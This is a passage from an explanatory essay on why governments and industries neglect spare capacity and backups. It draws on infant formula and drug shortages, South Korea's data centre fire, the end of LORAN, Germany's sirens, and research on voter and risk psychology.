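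Even that number is too high as a measure of backup, because a line that makes powder cannot make liquid. Formula for babies with rare metabolic disorders often comes from a single plant, and these babies cannot safely switch to anything else.

Foreign factories could not easily fill a gap, since imports supplied less than 1% of the market. Importers pay a tariff of 17.5%, and more once total imports pass a quota. They must also give the regulator 90 days' notice of a new formula and print American labels, with the ingredients in a set order and set wording for the expiry date. These costs are a greater burden for a company that would sell a few thousand cans than for one that sells millions. The Congressional Research Service judged the tariff a lesser obstacle than the notice and labeling rules. Imports from Ireland faced the full tariff, yet they grew faster in 2022 than imports from countries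 exempt from it.

The largest buyer also favoured big suppliers. WIC, the federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children, supplies more than half of the formula that American babies drink. When prices rose in the 1980s, WIC could not afford to serve everyone who qualified, so in 1989 Congress made the states hold competitions. In each state, the company that offers the lowest price after rebates wins the sole right to supply WIC families with standard formula, usually for three to five years. The rebates save the government $1–2 billion a year and leave WIC paying about $515 million for formula.

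Companies offer such large rebates because the contract brings them other customers. Shops give the winner's brand more shelf space, and families outside WIC buy it at full price. Companies sometimes sell to the government below cost for this reason, according to Food Politics, nutrition scholar Marion Nestle's blog. The winner has on average 84% of all formula sales in its state, according to a US Federal Trade Commission report quoted by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Only three companies bid between 2003 and 2013, and only two have bid since Nestlé left the American market in 2022. One smaller manufacturer told the National Academies committee that it could not bid because the winner must supply powder, liquid concentrate and ready-to-feed bottles.

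### The closure at Sturgis

In September 2021 a former employee told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates formula, that staff at Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, had falsified records and released untested formula. Several infants who had drunk powder from Sturgis fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that survives drying and can kill newborns. Abbott recalled powdered formula on 17 February 2022 and stopped production. The plant reopened in June but shut again within two weeks because a storm flooded it.

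Press reports estimated that the Sturgis plant made about a fifth of the country's formula. Two years later, the committee could not establish the true figure, because the FDA did not ask companies how much each plant made. Shops held enough formula for three or four days of sales and distributors held enough for two to three weeks, so there was roughly three weeks' stock outside the factories. With a fifth of supply gone, that stock could cover the gap for at most 15 weeks, or until early June.

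Parents did not wait that long to stock up. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) describes a survey of 178 families in which 20% had at least four weeks' formula at home. If a fifth of all families each bought four extra weeks' worth, they would remove 0.8 weeks of national sales from shops, more than a quarter of the stock. Manufacturers had also switched to larger tubs to speed up packing, so families who needed only a little formula had to buy a lot.

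Out-of-stock rates peaked that summer at 18–70%, depending on the place and the method of measurement, and exceeded 90% in several states. These figures somewhat overstate the shortage because they count missing products even when parents could buy substitutes. Stocks were still low in November, according to another Cato Institute account.

The WIC contracts spread the loss unevenly. Suppose Sturgis made half of Abbott's formula, and Abbott had 84% of sales in the states where it held the contract. Those states would lose 42% of their supply. In a state where another company held the contract, Abbott could have at most 16% of sales, so the loss would be 8% or less.

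States supplied by Abbott's competitors also ran short. Mead Johnson and Nestlé's Gerber had to pay rebates on formula that WIC families bought in their own contract states. In Abbott's contract states, Abbott paid the rebate, so the two companies kept the full wholesale price on WIC sales. This gave them a financial reason to send formula there instead of to the states that depended on them.

WIC families could normally use their benefits only for the contract brand. The Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, waived that rule within days, but it had the power to do so only because the COVID-19 disaster declarations were still in force.

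The government also flew in formula from abroad, and the FDA let eight companies sell 22 standard formulas that did not meet every American rule. Congress suspended the tariff on imported formula in July, two months after shortages became widespread. Imports peaked at about 3,000 tonnes a month, or roughly 7% of the country's normal use.

### Were the contracts to blame?

In its March 2024 report on the shortage, the FTC argued that a state relying on one manufacturer has trouble bringing in other brands in a crisis, and that the WIC contracts may make the market more fragile. But Food Fix's *FTC says WIC may make infant formula market 'more fragile'* points out that the market was more concentrated in the 1980s, when the system began. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The formula market scored 4,332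 in 1987 and 2,972 in 2022.

The National Academies' *Vulnerabilities and Recommendations* (2024) concludes from this history that the contracts concentrate sales within each state but did not concentrate the national industry. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because the market might have become even more competitive if smaller firms had been able to bid. The committee's more useful point is that the risk in a shortage depends on how much of the supply comes from one plant, so having ten brands is no safer than having one if the same factory makes them all.

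Splitting each state's contract between two companies would therefore have spread the loss more evenly, but it would not have increased the total supply of formula. It would also have been expensive, as states found when they tried it in the 1980s. If it had cost WIC half its rebates, the program would have lost $17–33 billion over the 33 years between the 1989 law and the Sturgis closure. Paying manufacturers directly for backup production lines would probably be cheaper, and the committee recommended tax credits to support them.

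Congress chose weaker measures. A law of May 2022 gave the Department of Agriculture a permanent power to waive WIC rules in an emergency, and manufacturers that recall formula must now pay rebates on the competing brands that replace it. A second law requires every formula maker to write a *redundancy risk management plan*, which may include alternative plants or extra stock. The law sets no minimum for either, and by April 2024 the FDA had published only a page of explanation. The Department of Agriculture's new rules even stopped letting states set technical requirements on reliability for bidders. The tariff returned in January 2023, and the manufacturers' duty to submit a recovery plan after a recall was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

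Infant formula production has remained about as concentrated as before, according to UC Davis. In November 2025 ByHeart, which had about 1% of the market, recalled all its formula because of an outbreak of infant botulism, and the country did not run short.

### Why injectable drugs are more fragile

Hospitals inject many cheap medicines whose patents expired long ago, such as anaesthetics, antibiotics and chemotherapy drugs. Manufacturers have to fill the vials in clean rooms, where filters keep bacteria and dust out of the air, and one lapse can spoil a whole batch. A clean room costs nearly as much to run half-empty as full, so owners run it around the clock and have little spare capacity when a competitor stops production. Moving a drug to another line can take months of tests and paperwork.

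Different companies' versions of a generic drug are interchangeable, so manufacturers compete mainly on price. American hospitals buy most of these drugs through *group purchasing organisations*, which negotiate for thousands of hospitals at once. A manufacturer that loses one of these contracts may lose most of its sales and stop making the drug. Suppose a company earns 50 cents on each $10 vial and sells a million vials a year. A spare filling line costing $5 million would use up ten years of its profit and bring in nothing in an ordinary year. Near-zero margins discourage companies from investing in quality or backup, according to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care.

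Having several suppliers may not help if they all buy from the same source. Of 75 drugs in shortage, 33 need at least one starting material that only one country makes, according to figures from the standards body US Pharmacopeia, reported in June 2026 by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Five common injectables, including epinephrine and the painkiller fentanyl, have been in shortage for more than ten years. Marissa Reigelman of US Pharmacopeia attributes these shortages to low prices and reliance on a single country for ingredients (McGovern, 2026, *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage*).

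### Cisplatin and saline

Cisplatin is a chemotherapy drug that cures most testicular cancer and treats many other tumours. The Indian company Intas made about half of the American supply at a plant near Ahmedabad. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found torn-up quality records there, some of which an employee had doused with acid, and Intas stopped production. The other manufacturers could not make up the difference. Doctors switched patients to a related drug, carboplatin, which Intas also made, and it ran short too.

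More than half of the 1,123 hospital pharmacists surveyed that summer had rationed, delayed or cancelled cancer treatment, according to *More than half of hospital and health-system pharmacists have rationed* by ASHP, the American association of hospital pharmacists. The FDA let a Chinese company, Qilu, sell cisplatin that the agency had not approved for the American market. Supply was nearly back to normal by September 2023, about nine months after Intas stopped.

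Baxter's North Cove plant in Marion, North Carolina, made about 1.5 million bags of intravenous fluid a day, roughly 60% of what American hospitals use. Hospitals need the bags to treat dehydration, dilute drugs and keep patients stable in surgery. Hurricane Helene flooded the plant on 27 September 2024, and Baxter at first limited many hospitals to 40% of their usual orders. Hospitals postponed operations and had some patients drink fluids instead of receiving them by drip. Less than two weeks later, Hurricane Milton threatened the Florida plant of B. Braun, another large manufacturer. The government helped move B. Braun's stock inland by lorry, but the plant escaped serious damage.

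Baxter restarted its first line about five weeks after the flood, but the FDA did not declare the saline shortage over until August 2025. The industry had a warning in 2017, when Hurricane Maria cut off Baxter's factories in Puerto Rico and left hospitals without small saline bags for months.

Concentration also makes it harder for regulators to decide whether to close a faulty plant. If an inspector finds a serious fault in a plant that makes 2% of a drug, the regulator can close it with little harm to patients, but if the plant makes half, the regulator has to weigh the risk that patients get contaminated medicine against the risk that they get none.

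### Why hospitals do not pay for reliability

A hospital would probably pay a little more for a drug that never ran out if it could tell which drug that was. But the label need not name the factory, and the FDA approves every generic version to the same standard. A buyer who sees two vials of the same drug at $10 and $12 can't tell whether the extra $2 paid for better filters or a larger profit. The manufacturer that spends more on quality therefore loses the contract to a less careful one. Michael Ganio of ASHP, in MedBound Times' *Drug Shortages a Growing Crisis for US Hospitals and Patients*, likewise says that buying at the lowest price removed the incentive to invest in quality.

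In 2024 the American Hospital Association asked Congress for a system that rates drug makers' quality management (AHA, 2024). Ratings would help only partly, because Medicare pays a fixed amount per case and the hospital must cover the full extra cost of a more expensive vial.

A hospital that paid for backup capacity would share the benefit with its competitors. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the same drug. Each year there is a 10% chance of a shortage that would cost each hospital $2 million, and a second plant that could prevent it would cost $8 million a year to keep ready. The plant would save each hospital $200,000 a year on average, well above its $80,000 share of the cost. But the plant's output would go to the wholesalers that supply everybody, so a hospital that refused to pay would save $80,000 and still get the drug. If they all reason this way, nobody builds the plant. Economists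 call this *free riding*.

Suppliers reduce free riding when they ration by past purchases, since loyal customers then get their usual share first. Long contracts reduce it further. Civica, a non-profit founded by American hospital groups in 2018, asks its members to commit to buying fixed quantities for several years, and in return holds about six months' stock of many of its drugs.

When production stops, the manufacturer loses only its sales, while patients bear most of the harm, as Texans did in the blackout.

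### Buffer stocks and shortages up to late 2026

Since October 2024, Medicare has paid independent hospitals with up to 100 beds the extra cost of keeping a six-month supply of essential medicines. Only about 500 hospitals qualify. Officials had considered paying every hospital to hold a three-month supply, but dropped the idea after critics warned that a rush to stock up would cause shortages.

If half of a drug's supply disappears, a six-month stock lasts a year, so a national reserve of that size would have outlasted the cisplatin gap. Fluids are harder to stockpile because the country uses about 2.5 million bags a day, and six months' supply would be around 450 million bags. One month's supply, or 75 million bags, would have lasted about 50 days without North Cove, long enough for the first line to restart but not the others. Hospitals also dislike the expense. One large chain built up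 six months' stock of some infant formulas in 2022 and later decided that was far too much and too expensive to keep.

The federal government has also revived the idea of storing raw ingredients, which it had dropped a few years earlier. In August 2025 President Trump ordered ASPR, the agency that runs the medical stockpile, to choose about 26 critical drugs and obtain a six-month supply of their active ingredients. Ingredients keep longer and take up less space than finished drugs, and a reserve would help if a foreign supplier cut off exports. It would have helped little in 2023 or 2024, because the missing capacity was in the factories that turn ingredients into sterile drugs in vials and bags.

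ASHP counts the drugs that are in short supply across the country each quarter.

| Date | Drugs in shortage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 309 |
| Early 2024 | 323 (record) |
| End of 2024 | 271 |
| June 2025 | 253 |
| End of 2025 | 216 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 227 |

The total number of drug shortages fell by a third in two years but has since risen for three quarters in a row. Medicare's payments reach too few hospitals to explain the fall. New shortages dropped to 89 in 2025, the fewest since 2006, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*. Older shortages persist, and the average shortage now lasts more than five years, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Shortages Are Declining* (2026).

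Cancer drug shortages have been getting worse again. Ifosfamide, which doctors use to cure some testicular cancers and sarcomas, went into severe shortage in 2026 after quality problems at a key supplier. *Cancer Drug Shortages Persist Into Fourth Year, NCCN Data Show* (Caffrey, 2026) reported that by September 94% of surveyed cancer centres were short of it, and some were still short of cisplatin and carboplatin. In July, *4 cancer drugs in shortage* (Twenter, 2026) reported that some manufacturers were discontinuing carboplatin and a related drug, oxaliplatin. In its third-quarter report, which *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, 2026) summarised in October, ASHP blamed disruptions at Pfizer and rising demand.

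## Why do governments switch off backup systems or leave them unfinished?

Governments have more reason than drug manufacturers to pay for backups, since voters can blame them for the harm a failure causes as well as for the cost of the backup. Yet South Korea left a backup data centre unfinished for years, the United States switched off its ground-based alternative to satellite navigation, and Germany took down about half of its warning sirens. In all three countries, the main system worked on almost every ordinary day while the backup was short of money.

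### South Korea's unfinished data centre

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs the computers of South Korea's ministries and many local services. In 2025 its three centres held about 1,600 systems, more than a third of them in Daejeon. Since 2008 the government had been planning a fourth centre, at Gongju, to keep public administration going even if two of the others failed at the same time.

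The government planned to finish the Gongju center by 2012. According to Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*, officials reassessed the project's feasibility twice and failed seven times to choose a contractor, so construction began only in 2019. Rising costs and another review interrupted the work, which ended in May 2023.

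Six months later the government's network failed across the country. An alert had appeared at 1:40 a.m., but officials had turned off the window that displayed such warnings, and nobody noticed for nearly seven hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*. The failure strengthened the case for a backup, but it also led officials to redesign Gongju, which postponed its opening again. They switched to *active-active* operation, in which two centres run the same services all the time and either can continue alone. That is faster than starting up a standby centre, but it costs more.

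In March 2024 an agency asked NIRS for a backup for a top-priority system. NIRS replied in April that it could not build any until it had decided how to back up systems of that grade, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the government's AI strategy committee.

Reports disagree about how much NIRS spent on Gongju in 2024. Asia Business Daily says it spent 19 billion of the 25 billion won budgeted, while Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, says the money went unspent. For 2025 the centre received only 1.6 billion won, or about $1.1 million. By the end of May 2025 the work was two-thirds complete, and the opening was set for October. The ministry's head of digital government later blamed budget limits for the lack of full duplication. Money was one cause, but the failed tenders and the redesign had also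 delayed the centre by years.

### What caused the fire, and what made it so costly

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a few weeks before Gongju was due to open, a battery caught fire in a server room at Daejeon. Workers were moving the batteries out of the room to prevent such a fire. The centre kept its batteries in the basement when it opened in 2005, put them beside the servers after 2012, and began using lithium batteries in 2014. NIRS decided to move them back after a fire at a private data centre in October 2022.

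In September 2026, South Korea's audit board published its findings on the fire. The contractors had illegally subcontracted the work to two firms not registered for electrical work, and NIRS had not checked who was doing it. The workers switched off only one of the eight battery racks, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* (김, 2026). The board presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. NIRS then asked firefighters not to spray water, for fear of damaging the network, and they did not start spraying until three hours after the fire began. NIRS had earlier refused a fire-safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone.

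These failures explain the fire in one room, but not why hundreds of services stopped for weeks. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and NIRS shut down the rest of the centre to protect them from heat. Officials first counted 647 systems offline and later 709. The offline systems included the emergency call system, the postal service's website and Government24, the portal where Koreans obtain official documents. One person had to postpone signing a contract for a new home because the portal could not issue a residence certificate, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*. Banks had trouble opening accounts because they check customers against government records.

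The damage was so great mainly because few systems had working backups. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of those. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Another 237 systems had backup copies, but NIRS kept them in the same room as the originals, where one accident could destroy both.

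The fire also destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where 125,000 officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, and NIRS had no copy. The ministry said there was no backup because G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage", according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The personnel ministry had reportedly told its staff to keep all their work there instead of on their own computers. Officials believed most final reports had survived in another system. Size is a weak excuse, since 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A secure, managed backup would cost many times more than the drives, but far less than a second data centre.

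Recovery was slow partly because NIRS had not decided beforehand which systems to restore first. It had no target times, so it began with the most badly damaged rooms. Of the 58 most urgent systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). NIRS had 693 systems running again at Daejeon by 14 November and moved the other 16 to its centre in Daegu. The last came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

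If Gongju had opened on time, it would have helped only the systems that already had a duplicate there, and only if staff knew how to switch over. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, prepared better. It built a recovery centre after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022, and it tests the centre by cutting power to its headquarters without warning.

### What the government paid for afterwards

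The government spent 178 billion won of emergency money on repairs in the autumn of 2025, more than a hundred times what it had given Gongju that year. For 2026 it planned to spend another 306 billion won on backups for Daejeon's systems. This included 212 billion won for active-active duplicates of 13 systems, or about 16 billion each, and 94 billion won for live copies of 121 systems' data, at under 0.8 billion each.

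The audit board put the damage at 351 billion won (about $260 million), including lost files and the time officials and citizens wasted. NIRS expects its equipment to last six to nine years, so the new backups will cost 34–51 billion won a year before running costs. Under the break-even rule, they would be worth buying for fires alone only if they prevented a loss like that of 2025 at least once every seven to ten years. A budget office could therefore reasonably have hesitated over full duplication, although Gongju was also meant for emergencies that could be far worse than a fire in one room. The same argument does not justify failing to keep a copy of the data in another building, which is much cheaper.

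The interior ministry has since regraded all of the country's public systems, about 15,000 in total, by how much the public would suffer if they failed. Systems in the top grade must now be restored within an hour, and those in the lowest within three weeks. The 13 duplicates cover the population register, the ambulance service and organ donation records, among others. Work on them was to start in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027, according to *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026). By then the 121 other systems are to copy their data to Gongju in real time, with servers to follow by 2028. The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

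The ministry's 2027 budget also puts large sums into backups, according to *내년 범정부 IT 인프라 대전환…클라우드·이중화에 예산 집중* (한, 2026). But in February 2026 the AI strategy committee counted another 8,207 public-sector systems that still needed a backup, and its timetable for them runs to 2030. Most need only a remote copy of their data. Completing these backups will depend on several more budgets, which legislators may write after years without a fire.

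### America's alternative to GPS

The United States had a working backup for satellite navigation and turned it off. The backup was LORAN-C, a radio system that the US Coast Guard had run since the Cold War. A receiver on a ship compared the arrival times of pulses from several ground stations to work out the ship's position, usually to within a few hundred metres. GPS, the American satellite system that became fully operational in 1995, was accurate to several metres, and most navigators changed over to it.

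LORAN was a valuable backup because it had so little in common with GPS. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so faint on the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. LORAN's signals were far stronger and used a much lower frequency, so a device that jammed GPS would not have affected LORAN. LORAN could also have given the time to phone networks, banks and power grids, which set their clocks by GPS. In 2001 the Volpe Center, a research institute of the US Department of Transportation, warned that transport was becoming too dependent on GPS and recommended backups. The government spent about $160 million modernising the LORAN stations, and in 2008 it chose an improved version, eLoran, as the national backup.

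President Obama's first budget reversed that decision the following year. It described LORAN-C as obsolete and promised savings of $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. Congress agreed, provided that the Coast Guard certified that ships did not need the system and the Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need it as a backup. Both did so, and the Coast Guard stopped most of the transmissions on 8 February 2010.

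A panel of experts chaired by Bradford Parkinson, who had led the original development of GPS, had unanimously recommended completing eLoran and running it for 20 years. The panel estimated that finishing the upgrade would cost about as much as dismantling the old stations. The government's strongest argument for closing LORAN was that few people still used it, and a backup signal is useless without a receiver. But officials had been proposing to close the system since the 1990s, which gave nobody a reason to buy a receiver.

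The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. If LORAN had prevented a tenth of the loss from a ten-day failure, it would have saved $1 billion. Spending $36 million a year on it would therefore have been worthwhile if such a failure happened at least once in 28 years. GPS has never failed for ten days. But in January 2016, an error of 13 millionths of a second in the satellites' time signal set off alarms in telephone networks and disrupted BBC digital radio.

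Britain kept its own transmitter at Anthorn in north-west England, and from 2014 its lighthouse authorities offered eLoran to ships at several ports, including Dover. A receiver needs signals from at least three stations to fix its position, so Britain also depended on its neighbours' transmitters. The service ended when France and Norway closed theirs at the end of 2015.

In 2018 Congress ordered a replacement, giving the Department of Transportation two years to set up a land-based source of time as a backup to GPS. The requirement applied only if Congress provided the money, and it did not provide enough. The department instead tested products from 11 companies and reported in 2021 that no single one could replace GPS.

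Jamming meanwhile became routine near Russia and in the Middle East. In April 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month, because pilots could not rely on GPS and the airport had no other suitable landing aid. In March 2025 the US communications regulator asked companies for ideas on alternatives to GPS. That November Britain announced £155 million for protection against jamming, including £71 million to develop eLoran, ten years after its ships lost the service.

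### Germany's sirens

West Germany had about 80,000 sirens to warn of air raids. After the Cold War the federal government gave up the network and offered the sirens to local councils, which kept about half of them, mostly to call out volunteer firefighters. As with the cuts to civil defence stocks, the justification was that nobody expected a war. Officials also thought that radio and television would reach people in other emergencies, but broadcasts only reach people who are awake and listening.

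In September 2020 Germany held its first nationwide test of public warnings since reunification. Many towns had no sirens, and the official phone app delivered its alert about half an hour late because too many authorities had sent warnings at once. The interior ministry called the test a failure.

Ten months later, on the night of 14 July 2021, floods in western Germany killed more than 180 people, most of them in the Ahr valley. The water also cut off electricity and mobile phone service, so the modern warnings failed. Sirens can wake people, and new ones have batteries, but they would not have solved everything, because the district in charge of the valley ordered an evacuation only after 11 p.m., when the river had already flooded villages upstream.

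The federal government then offered councils about €90 million for new sirens, at roughly €11,000 per rooftop siren. That would pay for about 8,000 at most, a fifth of the number Germany had given up. In February 2023 the government also launched text-like alerts that reach every modern phone in an area without an app. They are cheaper than sirens and can tell people what to do, but they need a working mobile network.

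## Why is spare capacity judged wasteful in calm periods?

The officials who let masks expire, sold the grain and took down the sirens mostly had reasons that sounded sensible at the time. Political scientists, economists, psychologists and engineers have studied why such decisions recur. Some treat the cuts as mistakes about risk, while others see them as reasonable choices by people who gain from the savings and will not suffer the losses.

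### Voters reward relief

Politicians may neglect reserves because voters do not reward them for keeping any. Healy and Malhotra (2009), *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward such spending, using data from about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They totalled federal spending in each county over the three years before each election, separating disaster relief from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for the national swing.

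A county that received $10 of disaster relief per person instead of $1 gave the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the government spent an average of $195 million a year on it, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. When a county received 1% more of it over two election cycles, disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.1% lower. Nationally, that is $49 million of damage avoided for $6.7 million spent, or about $7 per dollar within four years. Healy and Malhotra estimate the total return at about $15 per dollar over the life of the projects. That estimate is rough, and the statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. The next project funded would also probably return less than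 the average one.

Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. They did not reward money for local governments to clear debris. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the possibility that a later president would get the credit does not fully explain the lack of reward.

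Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about preparedness. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. Respondents also considered an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief.

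Survey answers don't commit anyone to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster prevention to voters at general elections. Voters passed nine (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them at general elections, though with only 11 cases the difference means little.

Both findings can be true, because the survey told people exactly what the governor had done, whereas hardly anyone hears about a county's new flood barrier in a dry year. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparation. If so, politicians have as much reason to neglect a reserve as if voters really were indifferent, but publicity might change that. Healy and Malhotra found a hint of this in Project Impact, a well-publicised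 scheme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in the counties involved than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

Public support for prevention also fades. When Gilens and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, and support for spending more on relief had fallen by 3.0 points. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and flood pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, though the two polls worded the question differently.

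### Memories that last nine years

American flood insurance shows how long such concern lasts. Homeowners choose each year whether to renew, at a price that the federal government sets and does not raise after a flood. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked policies in every community over 18 years, through 643 floods that the president declared disasters.

The number of flood insurance policies per person rose by as much as 9% after a flood, then fell steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Decades of flood records and detailed maps were available to everyone throughout, so one more flood should have changed few minds. A model in which homeowners weighed all 50 years of floods equally could not reproduce the rise and fall, but a model in which they gave recent floods more weight could.

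Towns that had stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded town also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large as that in the flooded towns. They bought more whether or not their flood history resembled the flooded town's.

Gallagher could not tell whether people forgot or moved away. The number of flood insurance policies fell back faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers who had never seen the flood contributed to the decline. Government offices also lose the people who remember, as Sweden found when it began to rebuild its grain stocks.

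Some of the homeowners who cancelled their flood insurance may have been right. Most pay 30–40% more than their expected flood damage, to cover the cost of running the scheme, so insurance is worth buying only for those who fear a large loss. Rushing to insure after a flood may be the mistake, and cancelling later may correct it. Similarly, a government that buys 50 million masks in a panic could be buying too many, and could be right to cut the stockpile later.

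### What quiet years teach

People treat a rare event differently when they read its odds than when they learn about it from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles, for points worth two cents each. Half read the odds. The rest saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for money.

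| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |

The choice in the first row resembles a decision about whether to keep a reserve, because the player either pays a small sum for certain or risks a large loss. Paying is slightly better on average, since a 10% chance of losing 32 loses 3.2 on average. Most students who read the odds paid, while most who sampled took the risk. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

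Small samples explain much of the gap. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its odds. In the last row's problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32.

An official's career is also a small sample of years. If a crisis has a 2% chance of happening each year, a minister who serves for four years has an 8% chance of facing one. Even a civil servant who works for 30 years has a 55% chance of never seeing one.

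Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect arises because small samples happen to contain too few rare events, and how much because people discount rare events even after seeing them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, described the first explanation, which came from Fox and Hadar, and looked for an effect beyond it. The remedy depends on the answer, because if small samples are the whole problem, a minister who reads a good estimate of the odds should decide much as the first group of students did.

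But officials usually had written warnings. American health officials had the estimate that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, and the Texas regulator had reports on the freezes of 1989 and 2011. The experiment may instead explain why risk analysts and budget officers so often misunderstand each other. The analyst relies on a description of the risk, like the students who read the odds, while the budget officer relies on the experience of 20 uneventful years. The analyst may be wrong too, since people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight.

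### Escapes that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, in failure or in a near miss, where only luck prevented failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one who failed.

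In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people had rationally lowered their estimate of the risk, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily changing the probability they would give if asked. According to Newswise, a later study of floods and hurricanes found that both risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

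Near misses can make people feel safer, depending on how they think of them. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people underestimated the danger when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who were told nothing. A near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. However, reminders of how close disaster came may only cancel out the false comfort, since people who hear about a lucky escape take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss, according to AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists.

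Most of this evidence comes from people's responses to hypothetical scenarios, and real behaviour is less consistent. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it missed the state. Dillon recounts a study that found this had little influence on who evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. After Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed Lee County, Florida, in 1992, homes in the county's flood zones lost 19% of their value relative to other homes there, so buyers evidently took the near miss as a warning.

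The American mask stockpile is a plausible example. The swine flu of 2009 was milder than officials had feared, and the stockpile did not run out of masks. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015 caused only a handful of cases in the United States, but it seemed to confirm that the government could rely on the market.

### Budgets that show only the cost

A politician who cuts a reserve usually gets credit for the saving and has left office by the time the reserve is needed. The hypothetical reserve in the break-even example costs $10 million a year, prevents an average of $20 million a year in losses and has a 2% chance of being needed in any year. A governor who closes it at the start of eight years in office saves $80 million and has an 85% chance of leaving before it is needed, even though the closure costs the public more than it saves on average.

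In 2001 Britain made the cost of idle goods more visible by adopting a reform called *resource accounting and budgeting*. The Treasury began charging departments 6% a year on the value of what they owned, as though they had borrowed the money to buy it. Stores worth £1 billion therefore cost a department £60 million a year, on top of the cost of warehousing. This *capital charge* had a sound reason, because money spent on unused boots can't be spent on a school, and the old accounts had made a warehouse full of boots look free.

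The charge covered only one side of the break-even rule, the cost of holding stores. A department that sold its stores paid less every year, but its accounts did not record the greater risk of running short. The Ministry of Defence also had its own reason to delay buying, because a central Treasury fund pays the extra costs of military operations. If the ministry held few stores, it kept the saving in peacetime, the Treasury paid for emergency purchases in wartime, and soldiers bore the risk that the goods would arrive late.

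The ministry had begun cutting its stocks before the charge came in. A 1998 defence review set a target of reducing their book value by about a fifth, or some £2 billion, over three years. In early 2003 Britain sent about 46,000 personnel to the Gulf to invade Iraq. That December the National Audit Office reported that the operation had succeeded, but that troops had been short of body armour, desert clothing and boots, and equipment for detecting chemical weapons.

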